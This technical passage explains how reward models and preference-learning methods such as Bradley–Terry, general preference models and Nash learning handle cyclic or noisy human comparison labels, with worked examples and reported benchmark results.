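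If the explanation is right, inferring a third label from two AI judgments carries the same risk as combining labels from two people, because each judgment may follow a different ranking. With people, keeping inferences within one short session reduces this risk. A model that receives each pair in a separate call has no such session, so it may follow a different ranking every time. At one or two cents per AI label, asking the model for the third comparison is usually simpler.

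## What a scalar reward model learns from cyclic labels

A scalar reward model has to give each item one number even if the labels contain cycles, so training produces a compromise. In the simple case of the adviser's three meeting places, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time.

### One number for each item in a cycle

Suppose annotators label all three pairs equally often and the model is free to give each item any reward. The upward push on A is then

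push on A = [2/3 − σ(r_A − r_B)] + [1/3 − σ(r_A − r_C)]

Each bracket is A's actual win rate minus the win rate the model predicts. If the rewards are equal, both predictions are 0.5 and the push on A's reward is 1/6 − 1/6 = 0. The same holds for B and C. The loss has only one minimum, up to adding a constant to all rewards, so training ends with equal rewards.

The model therefore predicts 0.5 for every pair, which gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 per label. Predicting the true probabilities would give 0.637. The difference is small because a preference that holds two thirds of the time is hard to predict. If each preference held 90% of the time, the model would still learn equal rewards and have a loss of 0.693, but predicting the true probabilities would give 0.325.

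The model would learn the same rewards, with the same loss, if annotators tossed a coin for every pair. We therefore can't tell from the rewards or the loss whether people are indifferent or have strong preferences that form a cycle.

In a real data set, chance puts one of the three items slightly ahead. By symmetry, each item is equally likely to come first, however many labels the annotators give. Training a chatbot on the rewards can then make it always give the leading answer, even if the lead is tiny. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give the example of two answers that split the population almost evenly. Without a penalty for departing from the original model, the trained chatbot always gives the slightly more popular answer. In the cycle, the chatbot could always give answer A, although two thirds of people would rather have C.

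### The choice of pairs can decide the ranking

If annotators label only A against B and B against C, the model can fit both pairs exactly, with a reward gap of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 between neighbors. Each gap gives odds of 2 to 1, which multiply to 4 to 1, so the model predicts A over C with probability 0.8, although the true probability is 1/3. Its loss on the collected labels is 0.637, the lowest possible, and it would fit new labels on the same two pairs equally well. If the labels covered B–C and C–A instead, the model would rank B first, and if they covered C–A and A–B, it would rank C first.

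If annotators label A–C as well, but at a different rate from the other two pairs, the result is a compromise:

| A–C labels per label on each other pair | Predicted P(A over C) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | A, B, C |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | A, B, C |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | A, B, C |
| 1 | 0.50 | all equal |
| 2 | 0.43 | C, B, A |

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves the general rule behind these numbers. Training finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, measured by average Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it. A pair that nobody compares has no weight, so the model's prediction for it depends entirely on the other pairs.

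Leaving out inferred comparisons therefore doesn't remove the transitivity assumption. In this example, adding them wouldn't change the fit, because comparisons inferred from independent labels occur in the proportions the model already predicts.

Inference does more damage if the software first takes a majority vote on each pair. Most people prefer A to B, and most prefer B to C, so every inferred comparison favors A over C, even though people disagreed about both pairs and most don't prefer A to C. If the software adds as many of these comparisons as there are labels on each of the other two pairs, the model predicts A over C with probability 0.91. The inferred comparisons also distort the prediction for A over B, which people labeled directly, raising it from 0.67 to 0.76.

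Treating a strong preference as certain can be risky even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that when the probabilities for two pairs are close to 0 or 1, small changes in them can greatly change the implied probability for the third pair. In its example, two models both predict k over j with probability 0.02. The model that predicts i over k with probability 0.9999 implies a probability of 0.995 for i over j, while the model that predicts 0.9801 implies only 0.501. Telling these models apart takes many labels. If the true probability is 0.9801, 50 labels on i and k will all favor i 37% of the time.

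The choice of pairs also matters when every individual has transitive preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio between the highest average satisfaction any chatbot could achieve and the average satisfaction with the trained one. Distortion is about β/2 for the best possible method and at least about β for standard reward learning, where β measures how sharply choices respond to differences in satisfaction. If standard training also limits how far the chatbot may depart from the original model, distortion can grow exponentially with β or be unbounded, depending on how the pairs are sampled.

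### Transitive closure of a cycle

The transitive closure of a cycle contains both labels for each pair of its members, because a path of arrows leads from every item to every other. If an item outside the cycle loses to one member and beats another, it becomes part of a larger cycle, and the closure also contains both labels for each pair it forms with the original members.

A single wrong label can spread in this way. In the earlier example with four summaries, the true order was A, B, C, D, and annotators labeled five of the six pairs correctly but put D above A. The labels therefore form the cycle A → B → C → D → A, which includes all four summaries. The closure then contains both orderings of each pair, 12 comparisons in total, and a model trained on them learns equal rewards for all four summaries.

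The model does much better when trained on the six original labels. It gives A and B the same reward, and C and D a reward that is lower by ln 3 ≈ 1.10. It therefore predicts A over D with probability 0.75, despite the mistaken label. So a scalar reward model can correct some wrong labels by itself, but only if the software hasn't already combined them with the correct ones.

### Rankings by total wins

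With balanced labels, the fitted ranking follows a simple rule. The push on every reward has to be zero at the end of training, so for each item a,

Σ P(a over b) = Σ σ(r_a − r_b)

where both sums run over all other items b. The left side is the item's total wins, counted in probabilities, and the right side is the total that the model predicts. An item with a higher reward always has a higher predicted total, so the order of the rewards must match the order of total wins.

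Ranking by total wins is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley–Terry training ranks items by this rule whatever the source of disagreement, including differences between people, changing criteria and mistakes. The proof assumes unlimited labels on pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each item any reward. Real data are much sparser. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that annotators typically compare each chatbot answer with only one other. The ranking then also depends on how the model generalizes from similar answers.

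Ranking by total wins can contradict a clear majority even when there is no cycle. Suppose three of five annotators rank three answers ABC and the other two rank them BCA. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, and everyone prefers B to C:

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 + 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 + 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 + 0 | 0.4 |

B gets the highest reward because it beats C decisively, and the model predicts B over A with probability 0.58. If C weren't in the data, the model would rank A first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review, lists this dependence on a third option among the known failures of the Borda count that carry over to reward learning.

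The strength of people's preferences is also lost. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users dislike the information by one point each, and 20% value it at ten points. Including it would benefit users by 1.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons. The labels would look the same if the 20% valued it at only a tenth of a point, and then leaving it out would be right. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels.

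They also tested what happens when one reward model learns from two criteria. In one half of a well-known data set, annotators had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. The researchers trained models on each half and on both. They then measured how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots, and how well it predicted the helpfulness labels:

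| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model falls between the other two on both measures. This fits the theory, since a harmful answer that looks very helpful can win enough comparisons on helpfulness to make up for those it loses on harmlessness. But almost any way of averaging two criteria would give a result in between, so the experiment isn't specific evidence for the Borda count.

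### Cycles that the model cannot see

Reward models for text don't set a separate reward for each answer. They compute it from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the answer, and two answers with the same embedding get the same reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how this affects the cost of cycles. They start from the excess loss, which is the loss above the minimum that a model could reach if it knew every preference probability, and prove that it splits exactly into two parts:

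excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same. The agreement loss comes from cyclic preferences among answers the model can distinguish, which no scalar reward can fit. A finer embedding reduces the embedding loss but can increase the agreement loss, because it lets the model distinguish the answers in a cycle.

Their example is the same cycle with probabilities of 2/3. If the embedding can't distinguish A from C, the model's best prediction is 0.5 for every pair, and all of the excess loss is embedding loss. If the embedding separates all three answers, the best prediction is still 0.5, but the excess loss is entirely agreement cost. The excess loss is 0.057 per label in both cases.

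To find out how large the agreement cost must be, Dong and colleagues add up the log-odds around each triple:

cycle sum = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A)

For any scalar reward, the log-odds are differences between rewards and cancel to zero. In the example they add up to 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08. The theorem covers rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than the preferences that the embedding leaves visible, and gives

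agreement cost ≥ (1/18) × average of κ × (cycle sum)²

where κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the three pairs. The average is over triples drawn at random with replacement, so it includes draws that repeat an answer and contribute nothing. Counted this way, the bound for the example is 0.012 and the actual cost is 0.038, so the bound captures about a third of it.

A cycle sum can be large even when the preferences contain no cycle. The choices in the snack experiment follow a consistent order, with KitKat first and fruit snacks last, but their cycle sum is 1.53, so the Bradley–Terry model couldn't fit them.

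Dong and colleagues conclude that an intermediate embedding can be better than a very coarse or very fine one. In their tests on synthetic data and on people's preferences for jokes and sushi, making the embedding finer lowered the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. But if a finer embedding keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one, every reward function that works with the coarser one is still available. With no other restriction on the rewards, the lowest achievable total can't rise. Cycles limit how much a finer embedding can help, but they aren't a reason to choose a coarser one, so the intermediate optimum must have another cause, such as imperfect fitting.

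The same split applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparison labels without a separate reward model. The paper also shows that repeated training doesn't reliably find the best embedding. In its setup, each round shifts the data toward answers with higher rewards, and the process can stop only when all remaining answers have the same reward. That follows almost directly from the setup and doesn't apply to a reward model trained once on a fixed set of labels.

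### Random errors average out and stable cycles do not

Random errors leave the ranking intact if there are enough labels. Suppose a share e of all labels is flipped at random. A preference with probability p then appears in the data with probability

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

Every preference's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by the same factor, 1 − 2e. With balanced labels, the order of total wins and the fitted ranking both stay the same as long as e is below one half. The model predicts less extreme probabilities but still ranks the right item first.

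Errors do make labels less informative. For two items of similar quality, finding the better one takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels:

| Share of labels flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed, relative to none flipped | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 25 | 100 |

Experiments with a fixed number of labels show a similar curve. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured how often a trained model's answers win against a baseline. When less than 30% of labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The models still won more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong, and three types of noise did about equal harm. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping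 40% of the labels reduced DPO's accuracy in predicting preferences from 63.6% to 55.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

Sun and colleagues tested reward models more systematically, in over 12,000 training runs. They used an existing reward model as the annotator, which made more mistakes on close pairs, with overall error rates from 5% to 38%. They then used each new reward model to pick the best of 500 answers. They compared Bradley–Terry training with a simple classifier, which learns whether each answer won or lost its comparison and uses the result as a reward. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong, and the classifier did better above that. The classifier would therefore do better at the 20% slip rate estimated from people's repeated judgments of chatbot answers, but like Bradley–Terry, it gives each answer a single number and can't represent a cycle.

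These experiments provide almost no evidence about cyclic preferences. Later papers on robust training, such as *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), also test their methods by flipping up to 40% of labels at random. A method can pass this test and still fail on labels that are wrong in the same way every time.

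Pukdee and colleagues compared the two kinds of error directly, with simulated preferences among 16 items. In one version, the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model. In the other, the researchers changed the probabilities so that no scalar reward could fit them, while keeping the best-fitting rewards the same. Shifting probability around a cycle has this effect when labels are balanced, because it leaves every item's total wins unchanged. The table gives the average error in the predicted probabilities, in percentage points:

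| Number of labels | Bradley–Terry holds | Bradley–Terry fails |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 2,048 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 32,768 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 131,072 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

With a thousand times as many labels, the error fell by 60% in the first case and by 35% in the second. The learned rewards came closer to the best-fitting ones in both cases, so most of the remaining error in the second case comes from the model's form, and more labels of the same kind would not remove it.

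The harm is greatest when every triple is a cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reports accuracies of 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9% for scalar reward models on four artificial data sets of this kind, while a model that can represent cycles reached 100% on all four. A scalar model can't get above 66.7% on such data, because any ranking of three items contradicts at least one of the three labels. Three of the four scores were close to that limit.

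A cycle does less damage to comparisons with answers outside it. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth answer that beats all three in the cycle. A scalar model could then get five of the six pairs right, including all three that involve the best answer. A chatbot trained on its rewards would still learn to give that answer, so a cycle among mediocre answers may do little harm.

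Huang and colleagues also trained models on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers and tested them on RewardBench 2. The scalar model scored 55.9%, and a model with an added cyclic part scored 57.6%. With a larger language model, the scores were 70.1% and 71.0%. These small differences suggest that cycles reduce a scalar model's accuracy only slightly on ordinary data. However, the benchmark mostly tests whether models can pick the best of four answers, so it would detect few mistakes within a cycle.

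## Correcting cyclic labels or modelling them

A developer who finds cycles in preference labels can change the labels until a scalar reward model fits them, or switch to a model that can represent the cycles. Changing the labels makes sense if the cycles come from mistakes. The more complicated model is worth using only if the cycles reflect stable preferences that the trained system should respect.

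### Finding the wrong label

A cycle of three labels doesn't show which label is wrong. Suppose an annotator has a fixed ranking, gets 10% of labels wrong, and has given three labels that form a cycle. On average, 1.1 of the three are wrong. Reversing one at random removes the cycle, but it restores the true ranking only 30% of the time and raises the average number of wrong labels to 1.4.

More labels on the same items narrow down which label to reverse. In the earlier example with four summaries, annotators labeled all six pairs and put D above A by mistake. The labels contain three cycles, and only D over A belongs to all of them, so reversing it is the only single change that removes every cycle. REPAIR reverses the same label.

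*ELSPR* (2025), a method for cleaning the data that train AI judges, also works on the graph of comparisons. It looks for groups of answers in which you can follow arrows from any answer to any other, and removes comparisons that make the preferences cyclic. People agreed with each other less often about the removed comparisons than about the rest. This is consistent with many cycles coming from comparisons between nearly equal answers, but also with Condorcet cycles, which arise from disagreement between people.

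### Cleaning 40 million comparisons

Most data sets have too few labels per prompt for this kind of search, so the evidence about which labels are wrong has to come from elsewhere. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used reward models trained on carefully checked labels. They collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources, nearly all involving AI-written text, and began with eight rounds of work on about a million of them:

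1. People labeled some of the pairs under a strict protocol, with search engines and AI tools to check facts and run code.
2. The researchers trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on AI-labeled pairs and tested it on the human labels.
3. Software retrieved unchecked pairs similar to those the model found difficult. If the model gave the human choice a probability of 0.5 or less, the software retrieved eight similar pairs. At 0.6 it retrieved four, and at 0.9 only one.
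4. Several AI models relabeled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples.

The remaining pairs went through two automatic filters. The first kept a label if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it, and otherwise left the decision to AI judges. The second used a "gold" reward model trained only on human-checked labels. It kept a label only if the gold model agreed with it and either the AI judges or the first-stage reward model did too. In total, the researchers kept 26 million pairs.

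Liu and colleagues write that their pipeline corrects or down-weights labels that create cycles. The steps they describe keep, relabel, drop or reverse labels, but none of them searches for cycles or assigns weights. Cycles disappear as a side effect, because every label that passes the second filter agrees with the gold model. That model gives each answer one number, so the labels can't form a cycle even where people's preferences do.

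Whether this improves the data depends on the reward model that does the filtering. Liu and colleagues asked people about samples of the kept and reversed labels:

| Filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| An older reward model | 69% | 57% |
| First-stage reward model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| First-stage and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

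With the older model, 43% of reversals would have replaced a label that people agreed with, compared with 8% for the two new models together. If the filter had often overruled stable cyclic preferences, people would have sided with the original labels more than 8% of the time. But such preferences were unlikely to be common in this data set, because about three quarters of the pairs had an objectively better answer.

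The human labels also mattered for training. In a test on an early version of the data, reward models trained on the original labels averaged 72.2 on a set of benchmarks after eight rounds. The cleaned data gave these scores:

| How the researchers cleaned the data | Rejected labels left out | Rejected labels reversed and added |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges and a reward model only | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| With guidance from human labels | 79.0 | 83.0 |

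These conditions are the most favourable for correction, with tens of millions of cheap labels, many plain errors, and a smaller set of reliable labels to check them against. The scores don't isolate the effect of removing cycles, because the same filter also removes every other kind of error. Benchmarks with clear answers also can't measure what the filter loses on questions of taste. The annotators followed criteria written in advance and discarded pairs they couldn't decide, and the researchers acknowledge that this may lose minority preferences.

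Their early experiments suggest another remedy, which is to state the relevant criteria for each pair. When they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, reward models tended to learn irrelevant features such as formatting. Stating the criteria reduced this problem and improved AI labels. It could also help with cycles that come from changing criteria. "A is steadier than B" and "C is faster than A" don't contradict each other, so a model that receives the criterion along with the label has no cycle to fit.

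### Whether people see their own cycles as mistakes

Correction is harder to justify if an annotator would give the same three answers again. The classic argument that such preferences are irrational is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and owns C. They would pay a trader one cent to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. They then own C again but have lost three cents, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

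The main objection is that people can look ahead. Someone who holds B and knows that they would later swap A for C is in effect choosing between B and C, so they keep B, having paid one cent for something they prefer to what they had. In 2000, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz answered with a pump that renews the offers after each refusal, which exploits even people who look ahead.

Even if the argument holds for traders, it has little bearing on labels. An annotator who compares robot clips never pays to swap one for another. If the cycle comes from pooling several people's transitive preferences, nobody in the group is irrational. The argument matters more for an AI system that repeatedly acts on cyclic preferences, since others could exploit the system.

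In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first had participants choose which rules, including transitivity, they wanted their decisions to follow. Participants then chose between lotteries and could revise choices that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many revised them to fit the rule. This agrees with Tversky's experiment, in which participants with cyclic choices were almost certain they had chosen transitively.

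The result supports having annotators correct their own labels. Software could show them their three conflicting labels and ask whether they want to change one. Their choices would identify which label to reverse, avoiding a random guess with 30% odds. The software should also let them keep all three, because people may change an answer just to look consistent. Annotators who keep all three would provide some of the clearest evidence of a settled cycle.

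### Arrows instead of single numbers

If some cycles are real, the model has to give each answer more than one number. The general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* gives each answer at least two, x and y, which one can draw as an arrow from the origin to the point (x, y). The score for a comparison is

score(A over B) = x_A × y_B − y_A × x_B

and the logistic function turns this score into a probability. Swapping A and B changes only the sign, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two probabilities always add up to 1.

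The score is the product of the arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from A's arrow counterclockwise to B's. If the arrows for A, B and C have equal length and point 120 degrees apart, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same amount. With a length of about 0.89, each score is 0.69 and each preference has a probability of 2/3, which reproduces the cycle of the adviser's three meeting places.

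Ordinary rewards are a special case. If y is 1 for every answer, the score becomes x_A − x_B, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with x as the reward.

To represent more complicated patterns, the model gives each answer several arrows and adds up their scores, weighted according to the prompt. If each answer has as many arrows as there are answers, the model can represent any set of preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The experiments used one to four arrows per answer.

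Other models can represent cycles by processing both answers together. They need one pass per pair, or 36 passes for nine answers, and their predictions can change when the answers swap places. The general preference model processes each answer once, so it needs only nine passes, and the order of the answers doesn't affect its predictions.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

One arrow per answer can't represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. If three equal arrows point 120 degrees apart, the scores of any fourth arrow against them add up to zero, so it can't beat all three. Two arrows per answer solve the problem for this cycle, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of arrows, some larger cycle brings it back. Their solution is to add an ordinary reward r:

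score(A over B) = r_A − r_B + cyclic score(A over B)

An answer with a high enough reward ranks above every answer in the cycle. In tests on artificial data of this kind, the combined model found the best answer sooner than the general preference model and was more accurate.

The idea rests on a theorem that any set of log-odds splits in exactly one way into a ranking part and a cyclic part that averages to zero for each item. For a small set of items, the split is easy to calculate. An item's score in the ranking part is its average log-odds against all items, including zero for itself, and the cyclic part is whatever remains. The snack experiment gives these values:

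| Comparison | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| KitKat over M&M's | 1.66 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| M&M's over fruit snacks | 0.32 | −0.19 | 0.51 |
| Fruit snacks over KitKat | −0.45 | −0.96 | 0.51 |

The majority choices contain no cycle. But the cyclic part is larger than the log-odds for M&M's over fruit snacks, so the ranking part alone puts those two in the wrong order. A cyclic part is therefore not evidence that anyone's preferences form a cycle.

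A trained model may not separate the two parts cleanly. The arrows must average to zero, because otherwise each answer's average cyclic score acts as a second reward. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues measured an average arrow of about (0.13, −0.51), where each arrow has length 1. The second reward can then reach about half the largest possible cyclic score. The researchers accept that the cyclic part may have learned some of the ranking.

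### Choosing an answer when preferences form a cycle

A chatbot still has to give an answer, so a model of cyclic preferences needs a rule for choosing one. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the choice as a game. Two chatbots answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. The researchers look for a chatbot that no other beats more than half the time on average, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium:

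best π = the π that maximizes the minimum over all π′ of P(π over π′)

Here π and π′ are policies, rules for how often a chatbot gives each answer. Such a policy always exists if the chatbot may choose at random.

In the symmetric three-way cycle, always answering A is a poor policy because a rival that always answers C wins two thirds of the time. The solution is to give each answer a third of the time, which no rival can beat. Munos and colleagues show that with a reward model, a tiny change in the population can switch the chatbot's answer, while the mixture changes only slightly.

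Suppose a third of people hold each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Always answering A gives one group its first choice, one its second and one its last. An equal mixture of the three answers gives every group its first, second and last choice a third of the time each. In this example, mixing is fairer between groups but doesn't make people happier on average.

In a three-way cycle, the Nash solution gives each answer a probability proportional to how far the preference between the other two lies from 50%. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 60%. The margins are then 40, 10 and 10 points, so the chatbot answers C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each. Ranking by total wins would put A first, and A would win 60% of comparisons with a randomly chosen answer, against 50% for the mixture. The game favors C because a rival could exploit A's weakness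 against C, but a chatbot doesn't face a rival in every conversation. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, call Nash learning more pessimistic than reward learning for this reason, and question whether it is always the right objective.

Nash learning and reward learning can also disagree when there is no cycle. If one answer beats every other more than half the time, the Nash solution always gives that answer. In the earlier example, three of five annotators rank the answers ABC and two rank them BCA. The Nash solution gives A, but a reward model trained on all three pairs ranks B first. A better result from Nash learning is therefore not evidence that the preferences were cyclic.

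In practice, the chatbot can't train against every possible rival, so the algorithm of Munos and colleagues trains it against a blend of itself and the model it started from. The reward for each answer is its predicted probability of winning minus one half, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, point out that an answer some people love and others hate can have the same win rate, averaged over opponents, as one that everybody finds acceptable. They replace the average with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight, and report better safety scores without a significant loss in win rate.

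### Real cycles or a more flexible model

The case for modelling cycles is strongest when people repeat the same cycle in their labels and someone needs to predict their choices within it. So far, the evidence for the general preference model comes mostly from other settings. The model scored perfectly on cyclic data, but the researchers had constructed the cycles. They took AI ratings of chatbot answers on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, then created cycles by labelling different pairs by different criteria. The experiment shows that the model can learn cycles, but not that ordinary labels contain them.

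On the benchmark RewardBench, the original paper reported a large gain for a small language model. Huang and colleagues later trained all the models again on similar data. The table gives the best average score for each type of model:

| Language model | Trained by | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Ranking plus cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Original researchers | 74.9 | 82.3 | – |
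| Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original researchers | 90.6 | 91.9 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |

The general preference model's lead on the smaller language model shrank from 7.4 points to 1.2, mainly because the Bradley–Terry model did much better the second time. The remaining gains can't come from predicting cycles in the test, since each test case compares only two answers. Using more numbers to represent each answer may just make it easier to learn what makes an answer good.

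Huang and colleagues see support for their model in its score on the RewardBench 2 prompts that have several equally good answers. With Llama, it scored 74.5%, and both rivals scored 73.5%. These percentages fit a set of 102 prompts, so the lead amounts to one prompt.

Chatbots trained with these models give mixed results too. The original researchers trained chatbots for three rounds with two methods, SPPO and GPO, which both learn from predicted preferences. They then had GPT-4 Turbo compare the chatbots' answers with its own. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favor long answers. Each cell gives Bradley–Terry first and the general preference model second:

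| Size of preference model and method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% / 45.6% | 40.0% / 36.1% | 2,136 / 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2% / 48.3% | 42.2% / 37.7% | 2,151 / 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% / 41.6% | 42.6% / 39.5% | 1,948 / 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% / 41.5% | 40.4% / 39.0% | 1,969 / 3,249 |

The general preference model won more often in all four cases, but with longer answers, and did worse in all four after correction for length. The researchers suggest that it may favour answers that cover several aspects of a prompt. If so, it has learned a preference for thoroughness, which a scalar reward could also represent.

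Huang and colleagues did improve the length-controlled rate, but with a training schedule that mostly ignores the cyclic part. In round t, their chatbot learns from

(1 + 1/√t) × ranking part + (1 − 1/√t) × cyclic part

Over three rounds, the weight on the cyclic part rises from 0 to 0.29 and then 0.42, while the weight on the ranking part falls from 2 to 1.58. In a test with the Llama-based preference model, this schedule reached 41.9%, compared with 40.6% when both weights stayed at 1. The opposite schedule, which starts with the cyclic part alone, reached 38.7%. These differences are small, but they suggest that most of the benefit comes from the ranking part.

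The results for Nash learning are no more decisive. Munos and colleagues compared 12 versions of it with standard reward learning on text summaries, using the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version won 59.8% of comparisons, but only five of the 12 won more than half. The researchers say they didn't intend to show that either approach is better, partly because the two relied on different trained models.

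Theory also predicts small gains if real preferences are close to a ranking. Koriyama and Liang prove that Nash learning stays close to a reward-based solution when the part of the preferences that no ranking can explain is small. In the training procedure they study, that part affects the result only from the second step on, so the first step gives approximately the reward-based solution.

A control experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could relabel the same training pairs with a scalar reward model, which guarantees labels without cycles, and then train a Bradley–Terry model and a general preference model on them. If the general preference model kept its lead, cycles in the labels could not be the reason for it.

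### Asking people about inferred pairs

Researchers can check how often inferred labels are right by asking annotators about a random sample of them. Liu and colleagues did much the same for the labels they kept and reversed. With a sample of 200 comparisons, an agreement rate near 80% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

The agreement rate is hard to interpret alone because people also disagree with themselves. It helps to ask each annotator about every sampled pair twice, with other questions in between, and compare how often the answers match each other with how often they match the inference. Three patterns would lead to different decisions:

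| Answers match each other | Answers match the inference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | The inference is about as good as a direct label |
| 68% | 64% | Labels are noisy, with no sign of cycles |
| 90% | 65% | Preferences are stable now, but the inference gets many of them wrong |

A fixed ranking with a 20% error rate would produce the figures in the second row. In that case, repeated labels would help more than a model that can represent cycles. The third pattern needs a follow-up, because preferences may have changed since the annotator gave the original labels. If an annotator contradicts the inference twice, the software can show the pairs that led to it again. If the annotator repeats those labels too, they have given the same cycle twice, which slips alone would rarely produce.

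Labelling 200 pairs twice produces 400 labels. At four seconds per label, this would take about 27 minutes for robot clips. For chatbot answers, *Human or Synthetic?* estimates 1.30 to 1.55 dollars per human comparison, so 400 labels would cost 520 to 620 dollars. The new labels can also replace the inferred ones in the training data.

The sample should include pairs from late in training, when cycles are most likely, and chains of different lengths. If agreement falls as chains get longer, the software can keep the labels inferred from short chains and drop those from long ones.

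A system can also test transitivity while it is still collecting labels. Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021), in *On Testing Transitivity in Online Preference Learning*, study how it can choose which pairs to ask about and when to stop. Such a test gives a yes-or-no result. To decide whether to infer labels, a developer also needs to know what share of the inferred labels are wrong, because a few cycles among thousands of pairs would do little harm.
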